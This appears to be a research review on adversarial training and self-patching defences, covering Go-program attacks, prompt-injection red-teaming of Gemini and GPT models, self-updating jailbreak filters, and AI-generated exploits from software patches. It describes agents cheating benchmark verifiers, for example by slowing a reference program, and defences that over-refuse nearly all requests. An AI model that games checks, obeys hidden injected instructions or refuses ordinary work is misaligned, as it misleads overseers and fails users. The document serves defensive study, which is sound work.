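KataGo's developer had been training it against the ring attack since December 2022. At first 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions that contained rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker, but new attackers defeated them. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of these attackers to the training. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to the next attacker.

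| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | same as above | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | trained separately | 512 | 81% |
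| After nine rounds | same as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit where most of the research took place. The other figures are from Tseng and colleagues. The rows don't form a trend because the attackers and the amount of search differ between them. However, every defender in the table lost at least 42% of its games to some attacker that had trained against it.

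The "gift" attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

The ring weakness might have come from the type of neural network. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer suggested that the network may evaluate whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The researchers now suspect that the cause is how these programs learn, since a program that only plays against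 itself may never face an opponent that would expose the mistake. A much larger transformer might still do better.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a KataGo network newer than the May 2024 one, so it is unclear whether further training has closed the gap. Tseng and colleagues see some hope. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and finding attacks took 18 times as much as training the defender to stop them. If someone could find varied attacks with much less computing, the defender could train on many more of them and might eventually learn the general idea behind them.

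### Why a fair test needs a new attacker

Researchers measure how exploitable a trained agent is by freezing it and training an opponent specifically to beat it. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opponent trains until it stops improving, and its success rate is the estimate of exploitability. This estimate is a lower limit, since a better opponent might succeed more often. By this measure, agents trained against a league of varied opponents were harder to exploit than the model they started from. But against agents trained with one of the simpler methods, in which each player learns independently, the new opponent still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

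An attacker that did well against one defence is a poor test of another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defended agents against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. For each defence, the researchers picked the strongest 5% of attackers (about 22). These groups overlapped very little. A developer who reuses the attackers that defeated the previous version could therefore easily miss the ones that would defeat the new version.

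### From board games to hidden instructions

Language models that act for a user can be attacked through prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads, to try to make the model do something its user never asked for, such as sending out private data.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company tested Gemini with automated attackers. The researchers wrote thousands of artificial conversations, each containing a different piece of private data. The attackers then tried to write a single hidden text that would make the model leak the data in as many conversations as possible, without knowing what any of them contained. Three attack methods revised their texts based on how the model behaved. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, in every setting at least one method produced a text that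 worked in over 70% of 500 test conversations, which the researchers had kept out of the attackers' training.

Developers can train the next model on attacks that worked against the last one, but Google's researchers warn that it may still fail against new attacks in the same situation, because hand-written attacks cover too small a range. To train Gemini 2.5, they turned successful attacks into thousands of varied ones. They also warn that testing against a fixed set of attacks gives a false sense of security.

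### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run the largest published experiment of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learns by self-play, mainly to carry out prompt injections. Training the attacker took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

In each training exercise, the attacker gets a goal and one place where it may insert text, such as a single search result. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the defender's reactions before it submits a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the submitted attack works and obeys the rules of the exercise. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by ignoring everything it reads.

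In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues then trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses, so it had to find each one's. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learnt to tailor its attacks to each defender.

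They also looked for forgetting. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. On held-out tests, the defender's robustness rose fairly steadily during self-play and ended higher than when the defender trained against attackers that did not learn. During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped as the defender learnt to stop a tactic, then recovered as the attacker found another. Despite these swings, both sides improved overall in these experiments instead of cycling.

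OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers trained it on the weaker half of the attacks set aside for this purpose and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out entire groups of tasks, including all programming tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

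Two further tests used the scenarios of a 2025 public competition. In the first, the researchers replayed the attacks people had written for the competition, and none worked against GPT-5.6. In the second, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against several OpenAI models in turn and could try out drafts on each. Its success rate fell from each model to the next and was below 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. That rate doesn't account for any filters OpenAI places around the model, so a real attacker might succeed less often.

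An average over attempts doesn't show how the failures are distributed. If the rate were exactly 4%, GPT-5.6 might fail every time in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest. Or it might have a 4% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, in which case an attacker with 50 independent attempts at any one scenario would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The developer produced these results itself, mostly on internal tests, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". They say GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and attempts to obtain forbidden content, so the figures are weaker evidence about those attacks.

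The attacker in these tests, GPT-Red, is also the one whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt to GPT-5.6 by trying out draft attacks, but the reported tests don't include an attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6. The attacker that defeated the Go program had been trained against it in this way.

The earlier GPT-5 models come closer to such a test. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI had been training its models with weaker predecessors of GPT-Red. GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and found working attacks on all of them. As in Go, defenders trained against one generation of attackers were still vulnerable to a stronger attacker that had practised directly against them. The comparison is loose, because GPT-Red used far more computing power than its predecessors and the paper doesn't give its success rate against each of these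 models during training.

### Self-play with smaller models

Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about equilibrium, also built Self-RedTeam, a self-play system in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious, and the defender answers them. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request.

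They compared this with training only one side. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. When the defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, it soon resisted nearly all of them but did less well on some attacks it had not seen. On one collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks on a model with 14 billion weights succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On another collection, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result.

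The gains were smaller against an attack system that plans a conversation over several turns and adapts to the answers. It succeeded in 76% of test cases before self-play and 66% afterwards. Against the version with 7 billion parameters, its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%. The success rates of two simpler adaptive methods fell by between a third and a half against the same two models. Much of the difference is probably because Self-RedTeam trains on single requests, so the long conversations were new to the defender. None of the three attack systems had trained against these defenders, and one that had might do better still.

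Over-refusal stayed low for most of the models. The exception was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed, which answered 99.2% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests before self-play and 80.6% after. Liu and colleagues also tested an existing defence that stopped almost all harmful answers from the ordinary Llama 3.1 by making it refuse nearly everything. On a standard test, the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

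### ARES and the cost of the last few failures

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can miss successful attacks, and the process then leaves those failures unrepaired. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem in the reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training encourages the behaviour it is supposed to remove.

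ARES looks for failures in both the main model and the reward model. An attacking model builds each prompt from a topic, role, goal and tactic drawn from fixed lists, favouring combinations that have worked before. The system first retrains the reward model on the answers it misjudged, then uses the improved reward model to retrain the main one. After both repairs, with 2,000 attack examples, the main model safely answered 91% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 86% when only the main model was repaired, with 3,000 examples.

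Liang and colleagues ran a second round of testing after the full repair, which used 4,000 examples. The share of test prompts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% in the first round to 4.3% in the second, though some of the first-round failures may have been mistakes by the reward model alone. They describe the remaining failures as complex or ambiguous cases in which people could disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

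They argue that removing these last failures would make the model refuse too many legitimate requests. This is plausible, but they didn't run a third round to test it. The closest evidence is an experiment in which they left out the training examples meant to prevent over-refusal. The share of safe answers on one safety test rose from 97% to 99%, while wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 19%. The model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and a more capable one might be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

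The 4.3% figure covers attacks the system can build from its lists. Liang and colleagues say that ARES may miss rare or long conversations and isn't designed for some known attack techniques, such as adding strings of meaningless characters to a request. The attacking model also isn't trained further, so it can choose better combinations but can't learn a tactic that isn't on the lists.

### Why the conclusions differ

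Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how the final attacker could adapt.

| Study | Defender | Final attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | Go program after nine rounds | trained separately against this defender | 81% of games at 512 visits |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | trained on models up to GPT-5.5, could try out drafts | under 4% of attempts |
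| Liu and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter model after self-play | no training, planned over several turns | 66% of test cases |
| Liang and colleagues | 1.7-billion-parameter model after one repair | no training, chose from fixed lists | 4.3% of prompts |

Before it faced new attackers, the Go program looked about as secure as GPT-5.6 does. It lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, even though they could query its network during play. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped testing there, they might have reported a success. GPT-5.6 faced a harder test than that, because GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios that GPT-5.6 had not trained on. An attacker with thousands of practice attempts against GPT-5.6 itself would have been a harder test still.

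Language models may also do better than the Go program because they can often defend themselves with a general rule that covers many attacks, such as never obeying instructions that appear in a web page. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, but passing does not save a threatened group, so the player still has to find good moves. GPT-Red's varied defenders and tasks may have helped GPT-5.6 learn such a rule, whereas the Go defenders in the nine rounds faced a single line of closely related attackers. The rule is hard to apply, however, because a user may want the model to follow instructions in a document, and attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning disguise where the text came from.

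OpenAI could partly answer this question by freezing GPT-5.6, training a new attacker against it, and reporting how the attacker's success rate grows with its training and number of attempts. OpenAI already plans to train stronger attackers for its future models, so much of this work may happen anyway. A low success rate would be good evidence that a model trained against varied opponents learns a more general defence than the Go program did, at least against attackers with a similar budget.

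## Do filters and rules that update themselves hold against new attacks?

Developers can repeatedly update the filter around a model instead of retraining the model. A new rule takes effect within seconds, and people can read it, unlike a model's new weights. Adding a rule also normally leaves the older ones in force, so a filter that only adds rules still stops nearly every attack it stopped before. But a rule written after one attack may not stop the next one, and every rule may block some legitimate requests.

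### What the learned rules contribute

Slater tested the self-writing filter, SISF, on a version of Mistral 7B that had no safety training. Requests that match none of the filter's rules go to Mistral. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether each answer is harmful, and after each harmful answer GPT-4 Turbo writes one of two kinds of rule. A pattern rule blocks requests in which certain words occur close together. A similarity rule represents the meaning of the harmful request as a list of numbers and blocks later requests whose numbers are close to those of the harmful one.

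The test used 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of direct harmful requests. SISF started with no rules and received the requests one at a time. The share of attacks that succeeded was 45.58% in the first version of the paper, from 2025, and averaged 0.27% over five runs in the revised version.

The rules blocked about as many of the 520 requests in both versions, 283 in the first and an average of 278 in the second. The main change was when the judge acted. In the first version, it checked answers after the user had received them, so all 237 breaches it found counted as successful attacks (45.58% of requests). In the second, it withheld every harmful answer it detected.

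Slater accepts that the success rate would stay low even without the rules. The 0.27% therefore mainly measures GPT-4o, which doesn't learn anything during the test. Slater credits the rules with saving time and money. Checking them takes 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second and needs a call to an outside service.

A held-out test gives a better idea of what the filter learned. SISF wrote 159 rules while it processed the first 260 requests. Slater then froze the rules and sent SISF the other 260. The rules blocked 178 of these (68.5%), the judge caught 81, and one got through. Only 45 of the 159 rules matched any of the new requests.

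Both halves came from the same collection, and nobody had written the second half to get around the rules. One of SISF's rules blocks requests in which a word like "teach", a word for children and a word for a gun follow one another closely. The same request in different words, or in another language, would pass. The 68.5% therefore depends on how much the two halves resemble each other. AdvBench also contains no long conversations, encoded requests or hidden instructions, all of which Slater lists as untested.

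The rules did much worse on 41 AdvBench requests that Llama Guard 4, a ready-made filter, had missed. Starting again with no rules, SISF blocked only five of these with rules it had just learned, and the judge caught the other 36. This is partly because 41 requests give the filter little to learn from. Attacks that one filter misses may also have less in common with one another.

### How false positives add up

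SISF wrongly blocked 0.38% of harmless requests with 46 rules and 4.38% with about 240. The kind of rule matters more than the number of rules. Slater ran SISF once with only pattern rules and once with only similarity rules. The pattern rules stopped 279 of the 520 harmful requests before they reached the model and wrongly blocked 5% of the harmless ones. The similarity rules stopped only 36 harmful requests and blocked no harmless ones.

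The table sorts the results by the number of pattern rules. Two of these numbers are approximate because they come from percentages.

| Test | Pattern rules | All rules | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity rules only | 0 | 161 | 0.00% |
| Safer model (Phi-3-Mini) | about 14 | 46 | 0.38% |
| Held-out test | 90 | 159 | 2.31% |
| Main test, average of five runs | about 134 | 240 | 4.38% |
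| Pattern rules only | 142 | 142 | 5.00% |

Each pattern rule seems to add about 0.03 percentage points to the share of harmless requests blocked. At that rate, a filter with 1,000 pattern rules would block about 30% of harmless requests, though the real figure might be lower because later rules may overlap with earlier ones. The trend is also uncertain, because each test used only 260 harmless requests and the five main runs differed widely. In the first version of the paper, 234 rules blocked none of 520 harmless requests.

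The judge also wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless exchanges in a separate test, mostly on sensitive topics. If the 4.38% counts only the rules, as the test description suggests, the whole system would block more than that.

Retraining a model can also cause over-refusal, but with a filter the operator can find the rule responsible and switch it off. SISF never deletes rules by itself. Slater suggests merging overlapping rules and switching off those that no longer match any incoming requests, and claims that switching off unmatched rules carries no risk. But an adaptive attacker may have abandoned a method because a rule blocked it, and can return to that method once the rule is off. Switching off such a rule also gains little, because a rule that matches nothing isn't blocking legitimate requests.

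### Attacks written for the current filter

Like a retrained model, a filter that passes a test on fixed prompts may still fail against an attacker who studies it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that most of the published defences they tested could be defeated by attackers who adapted to each one.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured one filter both ways in *RvB*. Their system sets an attacking AI agent against a defending one. Neither agent is trained, so only the target they attack and defend changes. In one experiment, the target was a filter in front of a small language model. The attacker took harmful requests from a public collection and had up to 30 attempts to disguise each one and get it past the current filter. The defender studied the disguises that had worked, wrote more general rules, and checked the new filter on three harmless requests for every harmful one.

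The filter improved over four rounds, but the attacker still succeeded with 55% of requests in the last round, down from 100% at the start. The average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.09.

The filter was also tested on fixed prompts from other collections, and its final version resisted 99% of those from JailbreakBench and all of those from AdvBench. But the initial version had already resisted 96% of the JailbreakBench prompts, even though the adaptive attacker beat it on every request. A high score on fixed prompts therefore doesn't show that the filter protects against this attacker. The 45% was measured before the filter's last update, because each round's attacks were run against the previous round's rules, and nobody tested the final version against the adaptive attacker.

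Huang and colleagues found no sign of forgetting, since later versions of the filter did better even against attacks from earlier rounds. They also report very few false positives, but they seem to have measured this on the same harmless requests that the defender used to check its rules. The estimated cost of a round rose from $1.00 to $4.31 as attacks became harder. Deterrence requires rising costs, but these sums wouldn't put off many attackers.

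### Repairs that work by breaking the program

In their other experiment, Huang and colleagues had the two agents attack and defend a small web application for pharmacies with ten known flaws. The attacker probed the running program and reported what it could exploit, and the defender edited the code. After five rounds, the defence held for nine of the ten flaws, though one flaw more or fewer would change that rate by ten percentage points. The attacker found only seven distinct exploits. If each exploit used just one flaw, the attacker never exploited at least two of the nine. No other attacker tested the repaired program.

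A defender can cheat by deleting something the program needs, so that an attack fails even though the flaw hasn't been repaired. Simple success rates don't distinguish this from a real repair. In their experiment, Huang and colleagues count a "true" defence success when the attack fails and the program still works, but they define a "fake" success inconsistently. Their text describes it as an attack that fails only because the patch broke the program, while their formula counts every failed attack, including those stopped by a proper repair.

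The difference between the formula's fake rate and the true rate is the share of cases in which the attack failed but the program broke. This share was zero in every round when an attacker reported flaws, but it reached 60% when cooperating agents tried to secure the program without an attacker. A self-patching system that counted only failed attacks would have recorded all of these cases as successful defences. Huang and colleagues think the attacker's reports helped because they told the defender exactly what to repair, so it didn't make sweeping changes to the code.

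### A weaker attacker with better information

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked and repaired verifiers, the programs that check an AI agent's work in many tests of computer tasks. A verifier is a kind of filter that should accept honest work and reject everything else. When the researchers asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks, the models succeeded on 323 (16%) without seeing the verifier.

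Each round of repair uses three AI agents. A hacker gets up to three tries at passing the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to reject the trick. A solver then does the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. Each task goes through up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of that time, and fixers working on different tasks can share their changes.

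The researchers claim that a weak hacker with this extra information can produce defences that resist a stronger hacker without it. They used the small model Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer, then tested the verifiers against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors. The hints described tricks that other people had already published.

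| How the verifier was hardened | Gemini with hints | Gemini without hints | Opus without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| Hacker can't read it, no sharing | 52% | 20% | 61% |
| Sharing only | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Hacker can read it, no sharing | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The information made a large difference. With neither form of help, the repairs did nothing to stop Opus. In one task, a hacker that could read the verifier noticed that the score was based on the speed of the agent's program relative to a reference program, so it slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't read the verifier, did not find this attack in 49 attempts.

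The gains were smaller on 77 more varied tasks from Terminal Bench. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39.2% to 16.7%. With hints about tricks people had discovered, it fell from 50% to 39%, and the most effective trick still worked in 72.9% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues add that changing the verifier can't fix every task. For example, if a task is to erase a file thoroughly, the verifier may be unable to detect whether the agent did so or only deleted it.

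The final attackers wrote their attacks without seeing the verifier or learning whether an attempt had passed, so they could not adapt. On KernelBench, the researchers scored the same attacks against every version of the verifier. This is a reasonable model of an agent that takes a test once. But developers also use such tasks to train models by reward, and a model in training gets feedback on what passes over many attempts. An attacker who could read a filter's code or keep probing it would have even more information. The results support the claim for stronger attackers who get no feedback, but they don't show what those attackers could do with the information the weak hacker had.

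### When the check on legitimate use is too narrow

The fully hardened KernelBench verifier reached its zeros only after an extra repair. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution for each task. The reference solutions never used the standard method of loading custom code, so nothing stopped the fixers from blocking that method along with the attacks. The final verifier rejected every honest solution that the two stronger models had written.

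In round 11, a fixer tested a solution of the usual kind, saw it fail and narrowed the check that caused the failure. Over the next two rounds, the loop overwrote this correction by importing the broader check again from other tasks. This regression came from the same sharing between tasks that had spread good defences.

After the loop finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked it to relax the verifier as little as possible. The verifier then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and still rejected every test attack. Relaxing the version from round 5 was less successful. It raised Gemini's success rate without hints from 0% to 61%, so that version had blocked attacks mainly by rejecting nearly everything.

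On Terminal Bench, an AI agent did act as solver, which prevented a total failure. The share of honest solutions that the verifiers accepted still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. A passing solver shows only that the verifiers accept one honest approach, and they may still reject others.

### Can attackers steer the updates?

In RvB and the hacker-fixer loops, the developer's own agents supply the attacks. SISF learns from whatever its users send, so an attacker can influence what it learns. Slater warns that an attacker could use prompts to make SISF create overly broad rules that block legitimate users, but did not test this.

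Security researchers faced the same problem 20 years ago with worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by exploiting a vulnerability. Automatic defences collected samples of a worm and built a signature from the strings of bytes that all the samples shared. They then blocked any traffic that contained all of those strings. Worm authors could scramble most of each copy, but the exploit needed certain bytes to work, and a good signature would consist of those bytes.

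*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how an attacker could mislead a system that learns worm signatures from samples, with Polygraph as the main example. The worm's author adds decoys, strings the exploit doesn't need, to every copy. The system can't tell which strings matter, so its signature includes the decoys. The author then leaves one decoy out, and new copies no longer match. When the system sees such a copy and corrects its signature, the author drops another decoy. With 400 decoys, the signature is useless until the system has collected 400 samples.

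A simpler version of the attack doesn't require the author to follow the updates. Each copy contains each of $\alpha$ decoys with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ decoys happen to be in all of them and end up in the signature. A new copy escapes unless it contains every one of these, so the share of attacks that the signature misses is about

$$1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}.$$

With $\alpha = 400$ and $p = 0.995$, the signature still misses about half of all attacks after 200 samples. Newsome and colleagues tested this on Polygraph with a real exploit, and the results matched the formula.

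They then simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a defence that watched 1,000 internet addresses and sent out each new signature instantly. Early in the outbreak, the worm infected about 1,000 machines for every sample the defence collected. An ordinary scrambled worm, which the defence could recognise after five samples, infected 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. A worm that dropped 400 decoys one by one infected 330,000, or 33%.

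The system correctly labelled every sample in the simulation as a worm, so a better judge wouldn't have prevented this. Newsome and colleagues also assumed that the system kept all its old samples and used them in each update. Otherwise, they note, an attacker could prevent it from ever settling on a correct signature. Keeping old samples was necessary here too, but it didn't make the system settle quickly. According to slides on *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved limits on how quickly any system that learns signatures this way can find the right one against such an adversary.

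Attackers can also turn the defence against legitimate users. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) demonstrated attacks that cause a system to write signatures for normal traffic, so that it blocks the service it is supposed to protect. Newsome and colleagues describe a related attack on a version of Polygraph that adds up evidence from many strings instead of requiring all of them. This version resisted the decoys described above, but if the worm includes strings that also occur in one kind of legitimate request, the system may have to either block those requests or miss the worm.

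A bad rule in SISF will probably do more harm by blocking legitimate users than by missing attacks. A Polygraph signature that requires every string to match can be too narrow, so decoys help attacks escape. SISF blocks a request if any one of its blocking rules matches. A useless rule therefore doesn't weaken the others, but an overly broad one blocks legitimate requests until somebody removes it. One rule, written after a request about identity theft, matched phrases like "avoid detection". Slater sees this as a strength because the rule would also have stopped a different harmful request, but it might also block a question about how some cancers avoid detection. An attacker could try to trigger more rules of this kind to shut out medical students.

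Decoys could still waste processing time. If a rule depends on a phrase that the attacker can drop, the next attack gets past the rule and reaches the judge. As long as the judge detects the attack, the harm is limited to delay and cost. An operator who trusted the rules enough to remove the judge would lose that protection.

### Checking a rule before it goes live

SISF lets a human operator switch off a bad rule, but only after the rule has taken effect. Requiring approval first would be safer, and in the revised design it would weaken security only slightly because the judge already holds back the attacks it recognises. Finding enough time to review the rules would be harder. SISF wrote about 240 rules in response to 520 requests, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 20 hours. An attacker could send many more requests to exhaust the reviewers or to hide one harmful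 rule among hundreds of reasonable ones.

A less demanding check is to try each new rule on a collection of legitimate traffic. In a follow-up to their 2006 paper, Chung and Mok argue that this doesn't solve the problem, and describe two more advanced attacks that such a check can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Past traffic can't include requests for a product that the company launches next week, for instance, so a rule that blocks those requests would pass the check.

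A test on a small collection of harmless requests is also likely to miss a rule that rarely blocks them. In the run with only pattern rules, 142 rules together blocked 5% of harmless requests, or about 0.035% per rule if they all contributed equally. Such a rule has a 91% chance of passing a test on 260 harmless requests, and the operator would need about 8,500 to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If a few very broad rules caused most of the errors, a small test would find those more easily. Either way, the operator should also test all the rules together, because rules that each pass alone can still block too many harmless requests in total.

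Newsome and colleagues suggest learning from samples that attackers did not write, as RvB and the hacker-fixer loops do. But the system then learns only from attacks that its own agents can invent. They also suggest working out why an attack succeeds, so that the rule covers only what the attack needs. This is easier for worms than for harmful prompts, because the vulnerability determines some of the bytes that a worm must contain, while a harmful request needs no particular word. Rules about actions, such as requiring approval for every payment, come closer to this suggestion, because an attack meant to make an AI agent send money has to end in a payment.

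## Can fast repair make up for incomplete protection?

An owner who can't find every flaw in advance may still be able to repair each one before anybody exploits it, or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage. Repairing an ordinary program takes four steps: somebody discovers the flaw, developers write a patch, they release it, and everyone who runs the program installs it. A self-patching system can speed up the first three steps, but installation often depends on other people.

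Installing a patch is rarely a problem when one company runs an AI model or filter on its own computers, because the new version protects every user as soon as it is deployed. With a web browser or print server, thousands of machines keep running the old version after the patch is public, and anyone can compare the two versions to learn what the patch repaired.

### A patch tells attackers where to look

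Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that software could generate exploits from patches without human help. Their software compared a program with its patched version, found the check that the patch had added, and worked out an input that would fail it. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from Windows Update patches. The method wouldn't work on every patch, but the researchers argued that defenders should assume attackers could do the same. They worried most about staggered releases, in which an attacker who receives the patch early can attack machines that are still waiting for it. They suggested several remedies, including sending everyone the patch in encrypted form and publishing the key later, so that all machines could install it at once.

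AI models can now turn patches into exploits for much more complicated software. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches. It also built 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models also built exploits, though fewer, when the company turned off their safeguards.

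Attackers can do this with a model that anyone can download. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that one such model, GLM 5.3, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. In open-source software, attackers can therefore start building an exploit before the fixed version is released.

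Something similar happened in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Corrected code and a demonstration video were public before the official patches of 21 October, according to Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026).

Attackers may be able to find an exploit with even less information than a patch gives them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source projects usually share the details of a flaw privately until a patch is ready, and Simon Willison comments that this practice seems incompatible with such fast discovery. This is one person's experience with one flaw, but a rumour narrows the search, as a patch does, and it reaches attackers before defenders have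 anything to install.

### From patch to attack without a human

On 16 November 2026, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced that attackers had begun to automate the whole process. Google's researchers had found an exposed server running a framework connected to several AI models. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that the framework continually compared popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, and when it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. Only two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't yet seen a fully autonomous attack system in use, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

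It is unclear how well the framework worked. The server contained data stolen from victims, but also tools for guessing passwords, which could explain some or all of the break-ins. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the framework had successfully attacked. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a comment in one of the framework's files called it a "pilot". Google's announcement also promotes its own AI defence product. The discovery is good evidence that somebody has built and used such a system, but much weaker evidence that it often succeeds.

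Google believes attackers may find it more efficient to target patched flaws than unknown ones. For a patched flaw, an attacker's AI has limited material to study, such as the code before and after the patch, the release notes and any published research. Finding a new flaw requires a much wider search.

AI also wastes defenders' time when it fails. After the PHP patches came out, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security researchers had to check them one by one.

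### How long do defenders have?

In late August 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws in PaperCut, a print-management system. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers had used AI models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, an attacker who probably also used AI hit hundreds of organisations, Riley reports. In another case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

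These cases are probably faster than average, since slow attacks get less news coverage. But the average time to exploitation had already fallen before AI agents became capable attackers. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put it at 63 days for 2018–2019 and five days for 2023.

Installing fixes takes much longer. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to use. Some organisations may have become faster since then.

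The table shows the share of machines still unpatched when an exploit appears. It assumes that each unpatched machine has the same chance of receiving the patch every day.

| Time to patch half the machines | Exploit after 1 day | Exploit after 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 99% | 95% |
| 7 days | 91% | 67% |
| 1 day | 50% | 6% |

An exploit that arrives after one day instead of four makes almost no difference to an owner who takes 55 days to patch, because nearly every machine is unpatched either way. Faster exploits matter most to owners who update within days and used to finish in time. Updating quickly still greatly reduces their exposure. When the exploit appears after one day, the average machine is exposed for about 17 hours under the fastest schedule in the table, compared with about 78 days under the slowest.

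Installing patches faster can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 127 flaws that attackers used in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 10.6 and 17.6 a month. Zero-days, which attackers use before a patch is public, rose from 8 a month to 11. By subtraction, flaws that attackers first used after the patch was public rose from about 2.6 a month to about 6.6.

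Most of the growth therefore came from flaws with a patch, as Google's researchers suggest, though they say only that AI may be the reason. Zero-days still make up about 60% of the exploited flaws in 2026, so TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) goes too far in summarising the finding as "not about zero-days, at all". However, these figures count flaws rather than victims. The PaperCut flaws began as zero-days, but the campaign against hundreds of organisations came after disclosure, when fast repair could still have helped.

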